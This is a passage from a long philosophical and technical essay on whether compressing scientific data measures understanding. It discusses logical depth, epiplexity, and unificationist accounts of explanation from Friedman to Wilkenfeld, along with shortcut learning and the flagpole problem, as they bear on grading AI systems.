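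Sophistication has a more awkward weakness when programs may run for any length of time. Chaitin's limit on provable complexity also limits provable sophistication. Finzi and colleagues say that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, whereas the largest AI models store terabytes. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (Epstein, 2024) shows that a simple set fits about as well as a complicated one for any string that shares little information with the halting sequence. This sequence is an infinite list of which programs eventually stop, and no computer can produce it. Epstein believes that every string in the physical world shares little information with it. If so, unrestricted sophistication would be low for every scientific record. Epstein's remedy is to allow only a limited list of models, as statisticians do with MDL. The 300 bits for Mars assume such a list, with Kepler's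 ellipses on it.

### The work of running a program

The program for π is short, but running it takes work. In the nineteenth century William Shanks spent years calculating 707 decimal digits of π by hand and made a mistake at the 528th. In 1988 Charles Bennett proposed measuring this work as logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce a string from its shortest program. Bennett's example was an ephemeris, a book that lists the positions of the Moon and planets for every day of a century. It contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the calculation. A record of coin tosses is shallow because its shortest program copies it out, and a string like 010101… is shallow because its shortest program runs quickly.

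Here is how the three records compare, in the same invented numbers.

| Record | Shortest description | Part that states structure | Work to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 1,000 bits | almost none | copying |
| Digits of π | 200 bits | at most 200 bits | a long calculation |
| Positions of Mars | 700 bits | 300 bits | a short calculation for each night |

*On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) defines the depth of a string x, with a tolerance b, as the shortest running time of any program for x that is itself compressible by at most b bits. Without this tolerance, a very slow program could set the depth even if a program one bit longer printed the same string immediately. Antunes and colleagues construct a sequence of strings whose depth, at suitable values of b, rises faster than any computable function, yet is computable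 if b is one bit larger. Depth is uncomputable in general, and its sensitivity to b makes it a poor basis for a score.

Depth also measures only the record, not the system that produces it. A system that has memorized an ephemeris and one that calculates from Newton's laws may give the same answers, and the depth of the ephemeris doesn't help distinguish the two systems. An examiner can learn from Bennett that a short description is of little use to anyone without enough computing time to run it.

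### Real patterns

Philosophers have used compression to decide whether a pattern is in the data or only in the observer's mind. Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a bit map, which copies them dot by dot, even if nobody has found that description.

Dennett's illustration uses six pictures of 900 dots each. The same program drew all of them in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white dots, then added noise to between 1% and 50% of the dots. Describing the blocks takes a few dozen bits, but an exact description must also correct the noise. If the noise flips dots at random, the corrections take about 73 bits at 1% noise, 422 at 10% and 730 at 25%. At 50% they take 900 bits, one for each dot, so the picture no longer contains the pattern, even though the same program drew it.

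A real pattern must also allow better-than-chance predictions. Dennett accepts that the same data can contain several real patterns, because one observer may prefer a crude pattern with many exceptions and another a detailed pattern with few.

Some patterns save computation as well as space. Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Some groups of cells persist as recognizable objects, such as the glider, which moves one square diagonally every four steps. Someone who knows this can work out where an undisturbed glider will be after 4,000 steps with one division, instead of updating every cell 4,000 times.

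Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, thinks the Game of Life is misleading in one respect, because a glider appears in only one kind of data. Scientists accepted atoms because very different experiments gave the same number of atoms in a given amount of a substance. An examiner could apply this to AI systems by checking whether a pattern that helps compress one kind of data also helps compress others.

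### Are scientific data compressible at all?

McAllister (2003), in *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data*, argues that sets of empirical data are incompressible because every measurement depends partly on perturbations that follow no pattern, such as friction, vibration and the observer's state of mind. In McAllister's view, laws pick out patterns that appear in the data only with some noise. Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, sets out the arguments for this position, including a historical one. In 1884 Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. It matched the measurements to one part in 40,000, which McAllister calls impressive but not a compression, because the formula doesn't reproduce the data exactly.

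Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe replied in 2005 that laws don't need to be exact to compress data, because the message can include corrections. They used minimum message length, a close relative of MDL, and pointed to dozens if not hundreds of papers that apply it to real data, on subjects from protein structure to wildfires. Balmer's formula shows how an inexact law can compress data. Writing a wavelength to six significant figures takes about 20 bits. The formula narrows it to about 30 possible values, and choosing among those takes about 5 bits. This saves about 15 bits per wavelength, so after a handful of wavelengths the total saving exceeds the bits needed to state the formula.

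According to Wheeler, McAllister answered that such a message still contains a correction for every data point, so an infinite data set would need an infinite message. Wheeler objects that nobody has shown that the universe contains infinite data. An examiner doesn't need to settle this, because any exam uses finite data. Even with infinitely many wavelengths, using 5 bits for each instead of 20 would be a saving.

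Benford's law, which McAllister discusses, is also evidence against incompressibility. In physical measurements the first digit is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time. A code that uses this saves about 0.3 bits per number, or nearly 300 bits on 1,000 measurements, before anyone has found a law. McAllister suspects that the effect comes from the choice of units, but the saving remains even if it does. McAllister is right that the noise can't be compressed, but the data as a whole can be.

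McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, makes the stronger objection that any data set can be divided into pattern and noise in endless ways. Sea level measurements contain an ellipsoid, about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers explain by the Earth's rotation. The sea is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because of uneven gravity. At Panama, the Pacific is about 20 centimetres higher than the Atlantic, partly because of tides, winds, currents and differences in density. Someone studying the ellipsoid would treat the other two differences as noise, but all three patterns have causes.

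McAllister then imagines keeping one cause the same while changing everything else that affects the measurements. With suitable changes, the shortest description of the new data would replace the pattern that the cause produces with one that, by assumption, corresponds to nothing. McAllister concludes that compression can't separate real patterns from bogus ones, and that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

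For a single data set this seems correct, but an examiner can collect data under many different conditions. The pattern of a planet's orbit will keep saving bits when the telescope, the weather and the observer change, while a pattern that fitted one set of disturbances by luck will not. If a pattern keeps saving bits, but only when a certain telescope is used, its cause lies in the telescope. McAllister would say that this only shows how noisy each pattern is in the new data, not which one is real. But the examiner wants to know which patterns a system can rely on, and the bits saved on new data are good evidence of that.

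### Observers with limited time

Sophistication sets no limit on how long a program can run, but scientists and AI systems have limited computing time. Finzi and colleagues use the same two-part code with a time limit. Among programs that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit, they choose the one with the smallest sum of program length and expected log loss. The length of this program is the epiplexity of the data, short for "epistemic complexity", and the remaining log loss is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with that much computing time can use, and everything else is noise to that observer.

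Whether the digits of π count as structure or noise depends on whether the observer has time to run the program that generates them. Pseudorandom generators are a sharper example. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that some generators can stretch a secret 128-bit seed into a million digits that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. The digits have low Kolmogorov complexity, since the seed and the generator are enough to reproduce them. Finzi and colleagues prove that the digits have nearly maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer who lacks the seed and whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length.

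They also measured epiplexity by training language models on cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, updated 48 times by a rule that set each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so each can be specified in 8 bits, but the models' log loss differed greatly from rule to rule. Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the loss fell quickly and levelled off, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30 the loss never fell, and the data were all noise to the models. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly as computing time increased, because the models found more structure, and epiplexity was the highest of the three.

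The order of the data also matters, though it barely changes Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games from the website Lichess. In one version each record listed the moves and then the final position, and in the other the position came first. With enough computing time, the second version had both higher entropy and higher epiplexity. They suggest that a model needs a richer representation of the board to predict moves from a final position. With little computing time the difference disappeared, probably because the models learned only surface statistics that both versions share.

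Unlike sophistication, epiplexity can be estimated from an ordinary training run. A quick method adds up how far the log loss on each new item during training lies above its final level. The total is near zero for coin tosses, because the loss never falls, and small for a simple pattern, because the loss falls at once. This method isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and the difference need not be an upper bound. A stricter method, typically 2 to 10 times slower, encodes a training run in which one network learns from examples generated by another. The quick estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in a similar order.

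Epiplexity is a limited guide to understanding because it counts any structure a model can learn, whether or not it is relevant to the task. An observatory's rounding habits count as much as the orbit of Mars. Epiplexity can also fall as computing time increases. In the Game of Life, an observer with enough time can simulate the grid from its few rules. An observer with less time has to learn the different kinds of object and how they behave, which may take a longer program. The size of a system's model is therefore a poor measure of how much the system understands.

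A better criterion is the share of usable structure that a system exploits when it predicts new data within a stated time limit. For another 100 positions of Mars, the examiner would set aside 400 of the 1,000 bits as measurement error, which astronomers can estimate by measuring the same position several times. That leaves 600 bits to save. A system that encodes the new positions in 420 bits saves 580, or 97%, and one that uses 700 bits saves half. The examiner would also change the telescope and the observer, and would give every system the same time limit, since a system with a thousand times more computing time might find structure in what the others have to treat as noise.

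## Explanation and understanding as compression: the philosophical accounts

Philosophers connected understanding with economy decades before they measured it in bits, by asking what makes an explanation good. For example, a physicist explains why heated water turns to steam by saying that heat makes the water molecules move faster, until they escape the forces that hold them together. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, asked what about such an explanation gives people understanding.

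Friedman found two popular accounts of explanation unsatisfactory. On the first, an explanation shows why people should have expected the event. But a falling barometer gives good reason to expect a storm without helping anyone understand why storms happen. On the second, an explanation connects something unfamiliar with something familiar. But most people are familiar with refrigerators and have no idea how they work, and physicists explain the reflection of light, which is familiar, by the behaviour of electromagnetic waves, which is much less familiar.

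### Counting laws

Friedman argues that science increases understanding by "reducing the total number of independent phenomena that we have to accept" without further explanation. In his main example, physicists once had to accept three unconnected facts about gases: the Boyle–Charles law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature; Graham's law, which gives the rates at which different gases diffuse; and the amount of heat each gas needs to warm by one degree. All three follow from the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Kepler's laws and Galileo's law of falling bodies follow from the same mechanics. If physicists had derived only the Boyle–Charles law, Friedman says, they would have swapped one brute fact for another and understood no more than before.

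Counting laws is hard because the same content can be written as one law or several. Anyone can join five laws with "and" and call the result one law, or split a law S into two by taking some consequence P of it and writing "P" and "if P, then S". Friedman's solution is to count only statements that people can accept independently, meaning that they could have enough evidence for one without having enough for the other. Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?*, make this more exact by counting evidence as enough when it raises a statement's probability above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 95%, and measurements of gases make the Boyle–Charles law 99% probable but the laws of mechanics only 60% probable. Scientists can then accept the gas law independently of mechanics. The five joined laws still count as five, because each has its own evidence. Splitting mechanics into the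 Boyle–Charles law and "if gases obey the Boyle–Charles law, then the laws of mechanics are true" doesn't make it two laws, because nobody would have grounds for the second statement without already accepting mechanics.

On the resulting definition, a law X explains a law Y if Y follows from X, people can accept Y independently of X, and X reduces the count. X reduces the count if adding it to the set of its independently acceptable consequences lowers the smallest number of separate laws needed to state that set. Mechanics passes this test because one law can then replace several. Friedman's notion of understanding is global, so the laws that remain may be as strange as those of quantum mechanics. Critics complain that science only replaces one mystery with another, and Friedman replies that it replaces many mysteries with fewer.

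Philip Kitcher found a serious flaw in the definition in 1976. Newton's theory consists of laws of motion and a law of gravitation. If scientists have separate evidence for each, these laws are already among the theory's independently acceptable consequences, and the other consequences follow from them. Adding the theory to the set then leaves the count unchanged, so the definition implies that Newton's theory explains nothing. Roche and Sober argue that changing the definition can avoid this problem, but they have broader doubts. A rose and a fire hydrant may both be red, and the right explanation gives each a separate cause, which unifies nothing. They also think that people confuse the indicator claim with the constitution claim. Unification may be a good reason to believe a theory without being what makes the theory an explanation.

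In *Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding*, Shaffer (2020) doubts that a smaller set of basic beliefs is always easier to understand. String theorists hope to derive general relativity and quantum mechanics from one theory, but the mathematics of string theory is harder than that of either. A contradictory theory would unify best, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Shaffer adds that no community has the computing power to check all its beliefs for consistency, let alone to find the simplest way of organizing them.

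Friedman's count also applies to the laws that a scientific community accepts, not to any one person's grasp of them. It can show that the community understood more physics after Newton than before him, but it can't distinguish a physicist from a student who has copied out the same laws.

### Counting patterns and pricing hypotheses

Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, keeps Friedman's idea but counts patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern consists of sentences with blanks, instructions for filling the blanks, and a statement of which sentences are premises and which follow from them. One of Kitcher's sentences is "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", where the blank A is for a gene variant, the blank P is for a trait, and "homozygous" means having two copies of the variant. If A is the sickling variant and P is sickle-cell anaemia, the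 sentence is about one disease, but a geneticist can reuse it for any trait inherited in the same way.

In Kitcher's account, the best way to organize a set of beliefs is the one that derives the most conclusions from the fewest argument patterns, provided that the patterns are stringent. A stringent pattern strictly limits what can fill its blanks and how the argument must run. Without the stringency requirement, a single pattern made up entirely of blanks would fit every argument. Kitcher doesn't say how to weigh stringency, the number of patterns and the number of conclusions against one another, and he accepts that some sets of beliefs may have no single best organization.

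People say that a tower's height explains the length of its shadow, not the other way round. Kitcher thinks this is because the best set of patterns derives shadows from towers, and that people regard the tower as the cause for the same reason. Most philosophers would say that the height explains the length because the tower causes the shadow. If Kitcher is right, a system that organized its beliefs well enough would get the causes right too. That may hold for science as a whole, but it isn't a safe assumption for a single set of data. Kepler's laws organize Brahe's tables very well, but they leave out a cause of the planets' motion, the Sun's mass.

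Schurz (2014), in *Unification and Explanation*, raises a different objection. The argument "whatever God wants happens, God wants P, therefore P" derives every fact from one pattern. Kitcher rejects it as not stringent enough. Schurz replies that adding a detail, for example that God has white hair, makes the argument more stringent without improving it.

Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert had proposed an alternative in 1994. They hold that understanding something means connecting it with one's existing beliefs in a way that makes the whole set more unified. To score unification, they give every statement a weight, with general or theoretical statements weighing more than particular observations. Adding a hypothesis lowers the score by the hypothesis's weight. Adding an observation leaves the score unchanged, and explaining it raises the score by the observation's weight, or by only part of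 that weight if the explanation is only probable or doesn't give a cause.

Suppose that a law weighs 10 and an observation weighs 1. A law that explains one observation gives a net loss of 9, while a law that explains twenty gives a net gain of 10. The two-part code works the same way, in that Kepler's third law was longer than a list of two periods but shorter than a list of three. Explaining facts by appeal to God gives a net loss however many facts it covers, because each fact needs its own premise about what God wanted, and that premise weighs more than the fact. If the appeal itself weighs 10 and each premise weighs 2, explaining twenty facts this way gives a net loss of 30.

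This also shows why some correct predictions explain nothing. In Schurz's example, Peter is flying past the third-floor window because one second ago he was flying past the fifth-floor window. The cause is real and the prediction is sound, but the premise needs explaining as much as the conclusion does. In the 2014 paper, however, Schurz treats explanation as a concept with several typical virtues, including unification, causes and showing that an event was to be expected. He says that none of them is both necessary and sufficient.

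### Counting bits

These counts require judgements about which laws are independent, how stringent a pattern is or how much a hypothesis weighs. Gregory Chaitin's count needs no such judgements once someone has chosen a programming language. Chaitin thinks of a scientific theory as a program that calculates the observations. A program as long as the observations explains nothing, and the shorter the program, the better the theory. This idea underlies the dictum that comprehension is compression, which Queloz and Beckmann quote from a 2006 essay.

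Chaitin's measure, however, leaves out the person who understands, since the shortest program that prints Brahe's tables has the same length whether or not anybody knows the program. Daniel Wilkenfeld's account is about what one person has in mind and can do with it. According to Queloz and Beckmann, Wilkenfeld was the first to bring compression in the information-theoretic sense into the philosophy of understanding.

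### Wilkenfeld's definition

Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* starts with an example from teaching logic. Just after cramming for an exam, students may recite more facts about logic than their teacher can. They may have memorized a 20- or 30-step derivation of De Morgan's laws. The teacher hasn't memorized it, but can work it out again from some basic facts, rules and rough strategies. Wilkenfeld's constitution claim is that being in the teacher's state is what understanding is, not just a result of it.

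Under this definition, one person understands an object better than another, in a given context, to the extent that the first person has an accurate representation of it with a shorter description, and a process that generates more useful information about the object from that representation.

- The object can be almost anything, including a law, a person, a painting or an event.
- The context sets the standard. A philosophy lecturer understands logic well enough to teach an introductory course, but might not count as understanding it when competing for a job with Alfred Tarski, one of the great logicians of the twentieth century. To say simply that someone understands is to say that they understand well enough for the occasion.
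- The information must be of a kind that is useful in the context. Knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses doesn't help. Some of the information must also be about which information is relevant, because a person who produces a flood of facts and can't tell which ones matter understands less well than someone who can.
- The representation must be accurate and mustn't generate much that is false. Wilkenfeld would drop the demand for accuracy if it turned out that false theories can give understanding. Some philosophers think that chemists did understand burning when they believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston.
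- Wilkenfeld measures the length of the description with a two-part code, as in MDL.

Wilkenfeld's main example is a proof that a system of logic is sound, meaning that its rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A fellow graduate student once memorized the whole proof so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten one step, even a trivial one, he would have been stuck. An experienced logician remembers the rules of the system and that the proof works by induction on the length of derivations, and fills in the rest. She would also be stuck if she forgot the rules or how induction works, but she has less to remember. If the full proof takes 20,000 bits and her outline takes 1,000, she produces twenty bits of proof for each bit she remembers, compared with one for the student.

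A critic suggested that "useful knowledge" would work just as well as a definition of understanding. Wilkenfeld answers that understanding lets people generate things they haven't learned, and that someone who can derive one new consequence of a theory is not equal to someone who can produce whole new proofs. Comparing what people have stored with what they can produce from it means accepting that compression matters.

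The definition doesn't mention causes, because mathematicians understand proofs and nothing causes a theorem. Wilkenfeld argues that causes aren't always central to understanding history either. Understanding the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand may mostly mean knowing that it started the First World War. Wilkenfeld had forgotten who the archduke was and who killed him, but guessed from the war that he was important and that his killers were foreigners, and both guesses were right.

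### Objections and replies

One objection is that some compressions are mere tricks with symbols. Suppose a proof contains a run of similar symbols. Someone could remember a rule for the run and memorize the rest, which shortens the description without adding understanding. Wilkenfeld replies that the definition is about people, who hardly ever store proofs that way, and that the compressions people do find useful mostly bring understanding. Even surface patterns can matter to a person. Knowing that the next patch of paint is probably blue tells a viewer something important about Picasso's *The Old Guitarist*. This reply depends on a fact about human memory, and it weakens the definition by allowing exceptions such as shorthand, a trick with symbols that many people have found useful.

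Another objection is that people can understand an event by knowing a single cause, with nothing compressed. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands why her father is late when he tells her that his meeting ran long. Wilkenfeld answers that his definition only compares people's understanding. His spouse, who has sat through such meetings, can also work out why they run late and how he probably felt, so she understands his lateness better. This answer is fair but incomplete, because it doesn't explain what the daughter's understanding consists of if she has compressed nothing.

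The definition also seems unfair to people with excellent memories, who have no need to compress. Wilkenfeld points out that a person can store the same thing in both memorized and compressed form. He knows the multiplication table up to twelve by heart, and he also knows that multiplication is repeated addition, from which he could rebuild the table. Memorizing something doesn't reduce understanding as long as the person also has the compressed version.

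Wilkenfeld raises the most awkward objection in a footnote. His example is a set of 22 measurements that follow a quadratic curve, apart from some random error. A tenth-degree polynomial has 11 adjustable coefficients instead of 3, so it can fit the points more closely. Wilkenfeld thinks that recording this polynomial would take less space than recording the quadratic together with the exact error at each point. By the definition, someone who remembers the polynomial then understands the data better, although most people would say the opposite. Wilkenfeld accepts this for someone who wants to understand only these 22 points. For understanding how the points fit into the wider world, he prefers the quadratic because it predicts new data better.

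He may have conceded too much. A polynomial with eleven coefficients usually can't pass through all 22 points, so it needs corrections too. If the errors are random and normally distributed, its closer fit saves about 9 bits of corrections on average, but its eight extra coefficients take about 18 bits at the usual MDL rate of ½ log₂ N bits each. The two-part code Wilkenfeld adopts would therefore usually choose the quadratic, even on the original 22 points. But the errors in a small data set will sometimes fit a complicated curve by chance, and then the objection holds. An examiner can avoid the problem by scoring predictions of new points.

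### One connective instead of five

In 1993 Paul Humphreys used an example from logic to argue against the unificationists. Propositional logic, the logic of whole sentences, usually has five connectives, but Henry Sheffer showed in 1913 that one is enough. The Sheffer stroke, ↑, means "not both", so A ↑ B is false only when A and B are both true. Here is how it can express the usual five, with the number of symbols in each version. Brackets aren't counted because logicians can avoid them by writing the connective first.

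| Meaning | With the stroke only | Symbols, usual connectives | Symbols, stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| not A | A ↑ A | 2 | 3 |
| A and B | (A ↑ B) ↑ (A ↑ B) | 3 | 7 |
| A or B | (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B) | 3 | 7 |
| if A, then B | A ↑ (B ↑ B) | 3 | 5 |
| A if and only if B | (A ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)) | 3 | 11 |

In 1917 Jean Nicod went further and derived all of propositional logic from a single axiom written with the Sheffer stroke. His version is much harder to understand than the usual one, which counts against the idea that understanding comes from having as few basic elements as possible.

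Wilkenfeld uses the example to support his own account. Most people, he says, can only memorize the stroke system by brute force and can't use it to work anything out, so it doesn't count as compression for them. He offers a second comparison in case the problem is just that the stroke is unfamiliar, while people already think in terms of "and" and "or". Gottlob Frege's system of logic uses only "not" and "if–then", which everyone knows, yet the later system of natural deduction still seems to have advanced understanding.

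Queloz and Beckmann give an answer that doesn't depend on human memory. The stroke makes the model shorter, because there is only one connective to learn, but it makes the data longer, because every ordinary use of logic takes more symbols. In a toy code with four sentence letters, the stroke system has five symbols, at about 2.3 bits each, and the usual system has nine, at about 3.2 bits each. Writing "A or B" takes about 16 bits with the stroke and 9.5 without, so the stroke adds nearly 7 bits each time. But the usual system also has to include definitions of its five connectives, and the definitions in the table come to 33 symbols, or about 77 bits. After about a dozen uses of "and" or "or", the usual connectives give the shorter total.

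This is a good answer, but it explains only part of the difference. Anyone who starts with the stroke can add the five definitions for 77 bits and carry on, and 77 bits seems too little to account for how baffling Nicod's axiom is. The rest probably depends on how human minds work, as Wilkenfeld says. A computer would have no trouble with the stroke, and engineers can build any logic circuit entirely from "not both" gates. Queloz and Beckmann add that the stroke does bring understanding to someone studying logic itself, because it is a discovery that one connective is enough. The value of a compression therefore depends on what the person is trying to understand.

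### Graphs instead of lists

Many philosophers think understanding is a matter of seeing connections, which Wilkenfeld's definition doesn't mention. *Compressing Graphs* (Morales Carbonell, 2023) combines this idea with compression. It proposes that the content of a person's understanding has the form of a graph, not a list of statements, and that people can compress it. A graph here is a set of points joined by lines, and both can carry information. The paper cites Georgi Gardiner's argument about two robots that store the same facts, one as a plain list and the other with links between related facts. Gardiner thinks the robot with the links is in the better state.

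For example, a graph of what determines the periods of Kepler's six planets might have 13 points, with one for the Sun's mass, six for the planets' distances and six for their periods. Each period would have a line from the Sun's mass and another from that planet's distance, making 12 lines. The same small pattern occurs six times, so the description could be compressed by giving the pattern once and adding "for each planet". The graph also shows which quantities would change if someone altered the Sun's mass, which a short formula for the periods may leave out. Morales Carbonell describes the form that understanding takes and doesn't claim to give a full theory of when somebody has it.

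### When the subject is a machine

Wilkenfeld takes understanding to be a state of persons, and remarks that researchers who want computers to understand are usually trying to imitate human understanding. Several of his replies to objections depend on this restriction. For example, he answers the objection about tricks with symbols by pointing to the limits of human memory, but he also says that memorizing patterns of symbols is a fine way for a computer to encode a proof. The objection therefore still applies in full to machines.

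The part of the definition about useful information still applies, because the people judging the machine decide what is useful. An astronomer can ask for the position of Mars next year, or for the length of the Martian year if the Sun were twice as heavy. A .zip file of Brahe's tables can't supply either. Wilkenfeld also says that real understanding involves applying what one has to new cases, which doesn't require a human mind.

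The demand for a short description is harder to apply to machines. Wilkenfeld gives two main reasons for valuing compression: it saves memory and guards against overfitting. Saving memory matters much less for a machine. Overfitting matters just as much, but an examiner can check for it directly with held-out data. So for a machine, a short description looks more like evidence of understanding than part of it.

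It is also unclear what to count in the length of a description. The logician's outline is short partly because she already knows how to do proofs by induction, and Wilkenfeld doesn't add that general skill to its length. But he can't leave out the process entirely. He criticizes an earlier theory of his own because it might credit someone who corrects mistakes in a proof by using a procedure more complicated than the proof itself. A person's knowledge of a subject is at least roughly separate from their general skills, but a neural network uses the same parameters for both, so nobody can simply read off how many of a language model's 14 gigabytes are about planets. The definition is comparative, however, so an examiner can take two models of the same size and ask which one generates more correct and useful information about planets, without working out the length of either description.

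Two other features of the account apply more easily to AI systems. Wilkenfeld sets no condition on how a person came to understand something, and allows that it may have been by luck, so a system that learned Newton's laws from textbooks could understand them as well as one that had discovered them. Wilkenfeld also holds that scientists who rely on computers understand their subject if they know roughly what result to expect and how to use the program, but that someone who only knows which button to press understands very little. Likewise, a language model that sends a question about Mars to an astronomy program and copies out the answer would understand very little.

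Queloz and Beckmann regard compression as only a by-product of understanding, and they apply their definition of understanding to any cognitive system, human or not. They consider a system's understanding deeper if its mental model of a domain is more compressed, more accurate or applicable to more kinds of data. They think people prefer short theories partly for social reasons. Experts have to show their competence quickly, and teachers have limited time to pass on what they know. A network trained only to predict is under no such pressure, so they expect its understanding to be opaque.

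Queloz and Beckmann express the balance between accuracy and shortness as a sum, L(D|M) + λL(M), where D is future data, M is the model, and λ sets how much the model's length matters. MDL in effect sets λ to 1. Queloz and Beckmann think a physicist looking for a unifying law might set it higher, and an ethnographer studying a particular culture might set it lower. Suppose a 300-bit model encodes 100 new positions of Mars in 500 bits, and a 2,000-bit model encodes them in 420. With λ at 1, the short model has the lower total, 800 against 2,420. With λ at 0.01, the long model does, 440 against 503. An examiner therefore has to choose λ before saying which model understands Mars better.

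## Compression without understanding, and understanding without compression

An examiner who grades AI systems by how much they shorten scientific data relies on an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Understanding a domain requires capturing its regularities.
2. Capturing a domain's regularities shortens descriptions of data from it.
3. Nothing else shortens those descriptions as much.
4. So the system that shortens the data most understands the domain best.

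The conclusion doesn't quite follow, even if the three premises are true. They imply that the best compressor has captured the most regularities, but understanding may require more, such as knowing what causes what. The premises are also open to doubt. Shorthand shortens astronomical tables without adding any knowledge of astronomy, and some people seem to understand things that nobody has managed to state briefly.

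### Shorthand and zip files

The stenographer who rewrites Brahe's tables is a problem for the claim that nothing else shortens data as much as understanding does. To use invented numbers, suppose the tables give each night's position of Mars on a line of 30 printed characters, at 8 bits per character, so that 100 nights take 24,000 bits. Most of each line is layout, units and the planet's name. The stenographer drops all that and writes one 10-bit number per night, or 1,000 bits in all, which saves 23,000 bits. Kepler's laws then bring the 1,000 bits down to 700, as in the earlier example, which saves only 300 more. Over 10,000 nights, the laws' share of the total saving rises, but only to about 2.5%.

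A defender can reply that the premise concerns the shortest description, not the largest saving. Shorthand alone never gets below 1,000 bits for 100 nights, and anyone who reaches 700 has used Kepler's laws or something equivalent. The reply is good, and an examiner should probably start counting from data already in the tightest available notation. This is easy with a table of numbers but much harder with a chemistry textbook, where a system can save most of the bits by learning English spelling and grammar, and nobody can say exactly which of the remaining bits are chemistry.

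Queloz and Beckmann don't dismiss the stenographer and the zip program as having no understanding. Even the zip program in effect predicts which strings will recur, well enough that researchers have used one to generate crude text. They call compression "promiscuous" because very different structures can shorten the same data. Kepler's laws help to predict where Venus will be, while shorthand helps to shorten any other book in the same notation. An examiner therefore has to ask which structure a system has picked up. The answer can be a matter of degree even for a system that knows only text. A program that guesses each word from the two before it has learned something about English, and one that has learned English grammar knows much more, though neither need know anything about planets.

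### Shortcuts

Shorthand is a matter of notation, but other misleading regularities are in the world itself. Suppose a network learns to sort photographs into water birds and land birds. If most of the water birds are on water, the network can do well by using the background rather than the bird, but it may then misclassify a duck in a field. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and some image classifiers rely on surface texture in the same way. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a shortcut compresses the data, but compresses noise rather than signal. "Noise" seems the wrong word, because ducks really do spend their time near water. A network that uses this fact will keep saving bits on new photographs from the same source, so held-out data from that source won't expose the shortcut.

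A perfect compressor would also take the shortcut, at least at first. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a two-part code for the correct answers. In an invented example, three models label photographs of birds. The first uses only the background. It takes 50 bits to state and leaves 0.5 bits per photograph to encode the label. The second uses the bird, takes 500 bits and leaves 0.3 per photograph. The third also infers from small details where the photographer was standing, and so which birds are common there. It takes 5,000 bits and leaves 0.2 per photograph.

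| Photographs | Background only | Bird only | Bird and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 550 bits | 800 bits | 5,200 bits |
| 10,000 | 5,050 bits | 3,500 bits | 7,000 bits |
| 100,000 | 50,050 bits | 30,500 bits | 25,000 bits |

With up to 2,250 photographs, the shortest message relies on the background. From there to 45,000, it relies on the bird alone. Beyond 45,000, it relies on both the bird and the location, and the model behind it may fail in new places. So more data from the same places eventually makes the best compressor less reliable elsewhere.

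Marty's team tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where a network had to decide whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape was the real clue. Its colour also correlated with the answer, but how strongly depended on the image's source. A column of pixels at the right edge carried a watermark, and each source had its own set of watermarks. The researchers used a prequential code to estimate how many bits each clue takes to learn, then calculated the dataset sizes at which the shortest message would switch from one clue to another. Networks trained on datasets of many sizes switched at close to the calculated sizes, with a correlation of 0.976 across the different versions of the task. However, they switched gradually, while the theory predicts abrupt changes. The images were simple and the clues were separate from one another, which is rare in real data.

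Marty and colleagues also write that comprehending the underlying structure of a dataset is identical to compressing it. But their own results show that a dataset's structure includes where the photographs came from, which is of no interest to someone who wants to understand birds. The remedy is to use more varied sources, because a clue that changes from one source to the next saves fewer bits. Freeborn's account likewise counts compression towards understanding only if the regularities persist under a relevant range of changes, though somebody still has to decide which changes are relevant.

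### The flagpole and its shadow

A system might learn only regularities that hold everywhere and still not know what causes what. The standard example, from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger in the 1960s, is a flagpole and its shadow. Given the height of the Sun in the sky, anyone can calculate either length from the other, but as with Kitcher's tower, the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse.

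Calculating shadows from heights gives the same compression as calculating heights from shadows. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the heights of 100 flagpoles and the lengths of their shadows at noon. At 10 bits per measurement, the full list takes 2,000 bits. If the rule relating height to shadow takes 50 bits, she can send the rule with either the heights or the shadows, for a total of 1,050 bits. This symmetry holds even with measurement errors. The joint probability of a height and a shadow equals the probability of the height times that of the shadow given the height, and also the probability of the shadow times that of the height given the shadow. The total log loss is therefore the same in both directions, however many flagpoles Alice measures.

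The length of the model can differ a little depending on whether it starts from the cause or the effect. If flagpoles come in four standard sizes and Alice records shadows at many times of day, she can describe the usual heights very briefly, but the shadow lengths vary widely. Starting from the cause therefore saves a few bits. However, causes need not be easier to describe than their effects.

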